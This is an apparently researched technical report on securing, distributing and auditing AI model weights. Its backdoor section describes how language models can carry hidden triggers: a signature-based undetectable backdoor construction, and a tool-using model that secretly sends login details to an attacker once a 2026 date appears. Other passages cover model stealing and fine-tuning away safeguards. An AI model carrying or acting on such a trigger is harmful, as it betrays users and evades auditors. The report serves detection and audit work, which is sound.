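| What the intruder reaches | Does the package protect it? |
|---|---|
| Weights in private repositories | Yes, if the content key is elsewhere |
| Manifests, with the model's size and number of recipients | No |
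| Customers' names and download records | No |
| A developer's upload password | Partly, because the intruder can replace files but can't sign them |
| Older versions of a model | No, because their signatures are still valid |
| Models that the hub itself runs for customers | No, because the hub has to decrypt them |

Old versions of a model are an easily overlooked risk. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in a medical model and uploads a new package, an intruder can replace it with the old one, and every signature and digest will still verify. Recipients can defend themselves if the signed manifest includes a version number and an expiry date, and their software refuses anything older than what it has already installed.

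An intruder can also change the signer's name on a model's page. Encryption doesn't prevent this, but a hospital that received the developer's certificate with its contract would notice the mismatch.

Encryption would therefore have protected unreleased or private weights from an intruder at the hub. This is a substantial benefit because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Encryption does much less for public models, which anyone can download. For those models, a signature is the useful protection.

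### Ciphertext that someone keeps

An intruder who copies an encrypted package today may be able to decrypt it later without stealing a key. If the developer used X25519 to wrap the content key for a hospital, an intruder with a large quantum computer could one day compute the temporary private key from the temporary public key in the package, combine it with the hospital's public key, and recover the wrapping key. The intruder could then unwrap the content key and decrypt the weights.

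An attacker needs to break only one recipient's entry, because every entry contains the same content key. Breaking the encryption on the weights directly is much harder. The best known general quantum attack on a symmetric cipher reduces the work of finding a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible.

The developer has to wrap the content key with a quantum-resistant method such as ML-KEM before it uploads the package. Rewrapping the key later doesn't help against anyone who saved the old manifest, because they still have the weaker version. Packages are less exposed if they contain no wrapped keys and a key broker delivers the content key separately. The thief would then also need a recording of the broker's connection to the recipient, and that connection would have to use a method that a quantum computer can break.

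How much this matters depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. NIST's draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) would stop approving the vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. Many general models will have lost most of their commercial value by then, but a model trained on patients' records may still reveal something about living people. ML-KEM therefore seems clearly worth its small overhead.

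Quantum-resistant methods don't protect keys from ordinary theft. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a 2026 attack in which someone sharing a machine with a victim can steal cryptographic keys during the brief time the keys are in GPU memory. The stolen keys included some designed to resist quantum computers.

### Copying a model through its answers

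A customer can also imitate a model without access to its files, by asking it many questions and training another model to give similar answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team made a model called Alpaca this way. The team collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500, and spent less than $100 on computing to train the smallest version of LLaMA on them. Alpaca imitated the style of the OpenAI model's answers, but it had different weights, and such copies often lack abilities that the examples don't cover.

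A model's answers can occasionally reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. This layer is a large table that the model multiplies by a list of h internal numbers to get a score for each possible next token. The lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, so an attacker who collects enough of them can work out h and the structure of the table. The attack did not recover the rest of the model, and a provider can make it harder by withholding detailed scores.

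An API provider can look for this kind of copying. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had identified three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer whose model runs in a sealed machine on the customer's premises can't see the customer's questions. The customer can also run the machine day and night, which at 5,000 tokens per second would produce about 13 billion tokens of training material in a month.

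The approved software could limit this without reading anything. It could count the tokens it generates and report only the total when it renews its authorisation. The developer could refuse to renew if the total far exceeded what the customer's business would need. An imitator could still stay under the limit by working slowly, and the reported total might be false if the customer can forge attestation.

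### Protecting the keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs data or unwraps keys on request but doesn't give out the private key. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had begun using such modules to generate, store and automatically replace its token-signing keys. There is a strong case for a model developer to keep its signing key in one, because the key signs only a small manifest a few times a year and the device can stay disconnected in between.

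An intruder who gains control of a computer connected to the module can still use it to sign a false manifest. But the intruder can't extract the signing key, so the forgeries stop once the developer cuts off access, and the module's records can show how many signatures it made. The content key is harder to protect because these modules are generally too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so the key has to reach an ordinary processor.

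Developers can also divide the authority to sign. The Update Framework, a design that grew out of a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel and colleagues on surviving stolen keys, lets software require signatures from several keys before it accepts an update. Suppose three employees each hold a key and any two must sign. If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

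3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Losing one key also doesn't stop the developer from publishing. The calculation is too optimistic if all three keys are in accounts with the same cloud provider, since one intrusion might expose them all.

The same idea can protect a content key K from a dishonest key broker. The developer picks a random value S₁, calculates S₂ = K ⊕ S₁ (⊕ means XOR), and gives one value to each of two brokers. Neither value alone reveals anything about K. An approved machine has to pass both brokers' checks and combine the values they send. This protects against stolen broker credentials but not stolen attestation keys, because if one broker accepts a forged report, the other probably will too.

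Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key stays useful. If Microsoft had retired its 2016 key in 2021 as planned, and its servers had refused it from then on, Storm-0558 could not have used it in 2023. A hospital receiving encrypted packages could go further by creating a new key pair for each model and deleting the private key as soon as it has unwrapped the content key. A thief who broke in a year later would find no private key that opened the package on the hub. The hospital would also have to protect or delete the content key. If it deleted the content key, it would need a new wrapped key from the developer to decrypt the package again.

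The last place to defend is the memory of a running machine. Model-serving programs usually put the weights in long continuous stretches of GPU memory, which makes them easy to steal. CloakLM, from Jain and colleagues, scatters the weights so that a stolen copy of that memory is hard to reassemble. It changes the order in which it loads the layers, moves pieces of each layer to random places, and fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic.

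Jain and colleagues tested the defense on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied GPU memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest, but the models answered as fast as before if the program rearranged the memory only occasionally.

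These results probably overstate the protection against a thief who adapts. Jain and colleagues' reconstruction tried different page orders until one gave a known correct answer. GPU memory comes in pages of 2 megabytes, so even 64 megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10^35 orders. But a thief might not need to guess the order if the developer adapted an open model, because most of the weights will be close to the published ones and the thief could identify each page by comparing it with the original. Jain and colleagues also simulated the attack on the GPU connection, without the physical equipment a real attacker would use.

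CloakLM assumes that the developer controls the server's operating system and that the thief is a neighbour in the data centre or someone probing the hardware. That suits a developer who rents servers, but a customer who runs the server can read the record of where each page went. Jain and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind works against someone with that access.

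## 2022 to 2026: auditing weights that others cannot read

Even if nobody steals a key, a correctly signed package may contain a dangerous model, and the hub distributing it can't tell. Hubs such as Hugging Face scan ordinary uploads for malicious code, but they can't scan the contents of an encrypted file, query the model, or check whether its weights are a slightly altered copy of a model they have already banned. Someone with a decryption key has to make these checks, and cryptographers showed in 2022 that even a key holder who reads every weight can miss a flaw the developer deliberately hid.

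### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a special input, called a trigger, switches on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as different last digits in the loan amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell the trick to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

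In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that h̃ puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. Depending on the version of the definition, the algorithm can either only query the model or also read all its weights.

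The result for examiners who can only query the model covers every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is also enough to build digital signatures. The attacker does the following:

1. It creates a signing key and a public key, and builds the signature check into the network.
2. The network treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
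3. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it answers normally.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and puts the signature in the other part.

To find a triggering input without the signing key, an examiner would have to forge a signature. The cryptography that protects a developer's manifest would protect this trigger equally well. Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. But someone who reads the weights may notice the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

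Their other main result covers examiners who have all the weights, but only for certain simple networks. One kind, based on a method called Random Fourier Features, computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. An honest developer chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest one chooses gᵢ and bᵢ with a hidden regularity, so that adding the backdoor key to any input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. Telling these numbers from honest random ones would require solving lattice problems of the kind that quantum-resistant cryptography relies on. The dishonest developer otherwise follows the customer's instructions exactly, so a proof of correct training helps only if it also covers the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one,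 since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Language models are far more complicated, and their developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept, and it is not evidence that any model in use contains such a backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to any training method, provided that the developer afterwards scrambles the program with a strong form of obfuscation, which the paper assumes exists. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an examiner tell them apart. This is a different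 kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can make a backdoor that a hospital cannot remove by training the model further. The developer can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that does not require finding the backdoor, in which the hospital adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

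### Detecting backdoors in language models

Some attackers can't choose the weights and can only slip bad examples into an honest developer's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what they can hide. If a set of labelled examples is enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognize the triggers too. If the triggers are too hard to learn from examples, the model won't learn them either, and the attack fails.

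Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. With a key designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The proof applies only when the defender has examples of triggers, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model usually lacks. It also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers in training, both of which a dishonest developer can do.

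Practical detectors do fairly well on backdoors that researchers have planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for training examples the model has memorised, picks out strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings by their effect on the model's output and internal workings. In tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to pin down the false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with the context.

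Other detectors find something related to the trigger without recovering it:

- *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports strings of apparent gibberish that set off harmful answers almost as reliably as the planted triggers did. The average difference over 712 harmful questions was under 5%.
- The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first for a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the phrases set off the backdoor.
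- In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The signals that detected a trigger did not always control what the model did next.

These results are useful to an auditor, who may only need to know that something is wrong. But an auditor who can only query the model through an API cannot use most of the methods, because they require the weights or the model's internal signals.

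### Giving an auditor the key

The simplest way to audit an encrypted model is to treat the auditor as another recipient:

1. The developer wraps the content key for the auditor.
2. The auditor downloads the same package as the customers, decrypts it and checks the plaintext digest.
3. The auditor tests the model, examines its internal signals, and tries retraining and quantising it.
4. The auditor signs a report that names the plaintext digest.

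The signature proves only that the auditor wrote the report, so readers have to trust the auditor's honesty and skill. But the auditor can follow up anything suspicious and, with enough hardware, can audit a model of any size. Most of the cost is staff time. The developer's main objection will be that the auditor holds another copy of the weights, which someone could steal. Working on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but then the auditor has to trust the developer to load the right model.

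### Tests inside a sealed machine

A trusted execution environment lets the developer and the auditor work together without showing each other anything. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, divide the work into three stages:

1. The developer can first have a sealed machine quantise the weights. The machine hashes both versions and publishes signed evidence that one came from the other.
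2. For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted weights to a sealed machine and the auditor sends its encrypted test program and questions. The machine runs the tests and publishes evidence that links the digests of the model and the tests to an overall score.
3. When a customer uses the model, another sealed machine fetches this evidence from a public log and stops if the weights it has loaded have a different digest. Each answer comes with evidence linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

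Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model to answer them. Readers don't have to trust the auditor to report the score correctly, but they still have to trust the hardware and check that the test program is sensible.

Schnabl and colleagues audited Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantised to 4 bits, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the cost on an ordinary GPU, which produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. The model in the enclave also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU, so quantisation and other differences in the setup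 can change the result of an audit.

Confidential GPUs remove most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce it to about five times, and the Blackwell tests described earlier found losses of only a few per cent with suitable software. An audit of a much larger model therefore looks feasible, but Schnabl and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion weights.

### Auditing secret software as well as secret weights

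The program that runs the model handles the customer's data, but the program's measurement alone doesn't show whether it is safe. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for the customer to learn more about its safety without seeing the code.

The design assumes that the developer may cheat by presenting forged or outdated certificates, or certificates that belong to different software. It uses two public programs, both running in trusted execution environments. A builder turns source code into a finished program, and an auditor program runs automatic checks on the source code. Anyone can inspect these two programs and compute their measurements. The developer and the customer's verifier then go through seven steps:

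1. The developer submits the secret source code to the builder and the auditor program, and gets a signed certificate from each.
2. The developer installs the finished program on the machine where it will run.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The running machine proves its measurement, m, by ordinary attestation.
5. The verifier checks the builder's certificate. It states that source code with digest h_S, built with settings that have digest h_C, produces a program with measurement m_B.
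6. The verifier checks the auditor program's certificate. It states that the source code and settings with digests h_S and h_C got a particular verdict under published test settings.
7. The verifier confirms that h_S and h_C are the same in both certificates and that m_B equals m.

The last step stops the developer from passing the audit with one program and running another. The verifier receives only digests, the test settings and the verdict, never the source code or the finished program.

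Imamura also explains how to use the design for model weights. No builder is necessary because the auditor program tests the weights as they are. It uses a confidential GPU to run a benchmark, such as one that measures how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. It then issues a certificate with the weights' digest and the score. Later, an open-source program loads the weights on the customer's machine, hashes them, and includes the digest in its attestation evidence. The verifier compares that digest with the one on the certificate.

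The developer decides which certificates to show, and this may be the design's most serious weakness in practice. If a poor model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of passing at least once. Imamura recommends that customers specify the test settings they require. Customers could also insist on a fixed random seed, or have the auditor program record each test in a public log before it starts, so that missing results would be obvious.

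Other weaknesses concern what the certificate covers. A certified score is weak evidence if the test is poor. An external library that the program loads can change while the program stays the same, so the customer needs separate evidence about the library. If a hardware maker revokes a flawed firmware version, certificates made under that version become invalid and the developer has to run the audit again.

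TEE.fail could also let a cheating developer forge an audit. Imamura therefore recommends running the audit on machines owned by a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider. Securing the audit is easier than protecting the model itself, because the audit can take place in a guarded data centre even if the model later runs in a hospital's basement. The verifier should still accept certificates only from processors known to be in that data centre.

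The prototype does much less than the design describes. It checks a Python script for syntax errors and common security mistakes inside an Intel SGX enclave, then signs the result. Imamura did not test a model or run the complete chain of checks, so Schnabl and colleagues' experiment is still better evidence that sealed audits work for language models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

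A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and doesn't depend on trusted hardware. For a model, *zkComposer* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider runs the model on a customer's question and sends back the answer with a proof. An audit could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
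2. The auditor sends its questions.
3. The developer runs the model and commits to the intermediate results as well.
4. The developer computes a proof that the committed weights produce these answers to these questions.
5. The auditor, or anyone else, checks the proof against the published commitment.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns, the auditor can choose a random column of numbers r and check that A(Br) = Cr. That takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong C will almost never pass. Modern proof systems extend this idea to committed tables, so the auditor doesn't need to see them.

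Solberg (2026) used *Sable* to prove the output of Qwen2.5-32B for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one Blackwell GPU, which cost 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. By comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known 2024 system, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights.

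Sable is fast partly because it calculates with small numbers that wrap around at p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion, as hours do on a clock. A false equation can become true after wrapping around, so Solberg has to prove that no intermediate value gets that large. The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. On a standard text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. An audit of the whole-number version is therefore indirect evidence about the model that customers run, unless the developer ships that version.

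Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides them. Anthropic tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, in batches of 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens. By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the sequence.

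A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token, so by Solberg's figures, proving the answers to 10,000 such questions would take about 26 hours on one GPU. That is practical for a one-off audit. But auditors of harmful behaviour often need long answers to open questions, which would take much more computation to prove.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast server takes to read the same input. He proposes checking the model in its ordinary number format, with a tolerance for rounding, and proving only a random sample of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song accepts this because he wants to catch API providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model, but an auditor can't accept a safety score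 if that many tokens could have been replaced. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof. Song is the paper's only author and works independently. His main complete test used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and he has not finished proving that the newest version reveals nothing.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI, rates zero-knowledge proofs as still needing research and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sells them. It also describes existing demonstrations as limited to small models, but FlashProve has made that description outdated.

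| Method | What readers have to trust | Cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with a key | The auditor | Mostly staff time | No technical limit |
| Sealed machine | The hardware, its maker and the test program | About 48 times a GPU without confidential GPUs, probably a few per cent extra with them | 8 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | 41 to 93 times running the model | 400.7 billion weights |

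Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that both trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. In an audit, this shows that the score is genuine. A model with a signature-based backdoor would still get a genuine and excellent score, because none of the test questions would contain the trigger. An auditor who can read the weights has at least a chance of noticing something odd. For a high-risk model, it is probably best to give a few trusted auditors a key and let everyone else check the routine scores through a sealed machine.

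### From the audit report to the running model

A hospital that reads a favorable audit report needs to know that the report covers the model answering its questions. Several separate checks link the report to that model.

| What has to match | How to check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The report and a set of weights | The report names the plaintext digest | The auditor tested an API or a different precision |
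| Those weights and the delivered package | The recipient hashes the decrypted weights | The recipient's software skips the comparison |
| The package and the running model | The approved program hashes the weights it loads and reports the digest | Someone forges the attestation or adds an adapter |
| The tested setup and the one in use | The evidence also covers prompts, settings and tools | The customer changes them after the audit |

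An auditor who tested the model through an API cannot do the first check, because an API returns answers but no digest. The developer could supply a digest, but the auditor would have to trust that it was correct.

The second check needs someone who can decrypt the package, for the reasons given earlier about key commitment. This is normally the recipient, but a sealed audit program could also decrypt the developer's package, compute both digests, run the tests, and sign the digests together with the score. A hub without the key could then confirm that the encrypted file it offers is the one the program tested. This is probably the closest an intermediary can come to checking a model's behaviour. Nikolaichuk's provenance records could provide part of this, but they have no place for test results.

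A zero-knowledge proof refers to a commitment rather than an ordinary digest, so a recipient needs an additional step to link the proof to the weights it received. With Sable, the recipient can decrypt the weights, convert them to the whole-number version and recompute the commitment. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so the recipient would also need the random values that the developer used to make it. Without this link, a hospital would know that some committed model had passed the audit, but not that it had received that model.

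The third check depends on attestation. Schnabl and colleagues' program compares the digest before it answers any questions, so a customer can't be given different weights by mistake. But the program also has to look for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing the main file. If it hashes only the main file, the digest will match the report even if an adapter has been added.

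### Changes after delivery

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can undo the behaviour that an auditor measured. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

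A recipient with the content key can do this to any model. The digest of the weights will change, but nobody will notice if the recipient doesn't report it. In a sealed machine, the developer can approve only software that has no fine-tuning function and refuses adapters. Sealed distribution helps keep a model in its audited state, which open weights can't do. But a hospital can't adapt the sealed model to its own records without asking the developer for a version of the software that allows it, and the adapted model would need another audit.

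*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research on backdoors that fine-tuning activates, even when the person fine-tuning the model means no harm. The original model behaves well in every test, but the harmful behaviour appears once the hospital trains the model on its own data. An auditor who expects customers to fine-tune a model should fine-tune it too and test the result.

Prompts and tools can also change what a model does without altering its weights. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model that can use software tools and behaves normally until its instructions give a date in 2026. It then does what the user asked but also sends login details to an attacker. An auditor who tested it with an earlier date or without tools would have missed this.

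The audit report should therefore list the instructions, settings and tools that the auditor used, and the running program can include their digests in its attestation evidence. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions and the rules for choosing each token as well as the weights. But a digest can identify a tool without fixing its results, because a search engine or a hospital database gives different results from one day to the next. Song explicitly states that his proofs do not cover whether outside tools' answers are true. Customers also have good reasons to write their own instructions, and testing only one set provides little information about the others, so it makes sense for auditors to test many sets and state which kinds of use they represent.

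### Open weights or selected examiners

Advocates of open weights argue that a handful of auditors will miss problems that a large community would find. If each examiner had an independent 5% chance of noticing a flaw, three auditors would find it about 14% of the time and 100 volunteers more than 99% of the time. Research on backdoors gives this argument some support. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested its method on backdoored models that other researchers had published, one of them built on Meta's Llama 2. Outsiders would have found this work hard to do with sealed weights.

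But researchers had planted the backdoors in those models to test their methods. The experiments are good evidence that open weights help people develop detectors, but weaker evidence that volunteers will find a backdoor in a model released for real use. Most people who download a model never examine it, and those who do often use the same tools, so if one misses a backdoor, the others are more likely to miss it too. A paid auditor with several months might do better than many casual users.

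Advocates of sealed weights make the simpler argument that a developer can't take back a published file, as the LLaMA leak showed. If examiners discover that an open model helps people make weapons, it is too late to withdraw the copies, and the original's safeguards offer little protection because the model is easy to fine-tune.

Gomes replies that restricting open weights doesn't solve the fine-tuning problem. The experiment with ten examples worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API, as well as on Llama 2. He also argues that people who can't get a model legally may turn to less supervised sources, citing a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He adds that many countries lack the computing power to train their own models, so open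 weights may be their best way to avoid depending on foreign providers.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that closed models have the same weakness, but the consequences may differ. OpenAI can inspect the training examples, block a customer or end the fine-tuning service, while the developer of an open model can do none of these. The survey covers staff who ignore their employers' rules, and is little evidence of what would happen if developers sealed more models. Gomes's point about dependence is harder to answer, because a country that relies on sealed models needs the developer's continued permission to run them, even on its own machines.

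For most models, the benefits of open examination probably outweigh the risks, because the models can't do much harm. But if a model could help someone cause mass casualties, the permanence of publication seems a decisive reason not to publish its weights. Its developer can still bring in more examiners by wrapping the key for ten or twenty independent teams. Someone else should choose the teams, since a developer may prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy.

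### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not the developer agrees. The Office can do so when the documents it has requested from the developer do not establish whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also investigate models with systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

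For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to a model through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry it out. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to general-purpose models, so they may not cover a model that a hospital group has trained for one task, although other parts of the Act may apply to how hospitals use it.

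Article 92 doesn't mention weights. A wrapped key or a session in a sealed machine would seem to count as suitable technical means, but a developer might argue that an API is enough. Through an API, the Commission could test how a model behaves but could not compute a plaintext digest, so it could not confirm by itself that the model it tested was the one in the customers' encrypted packages.
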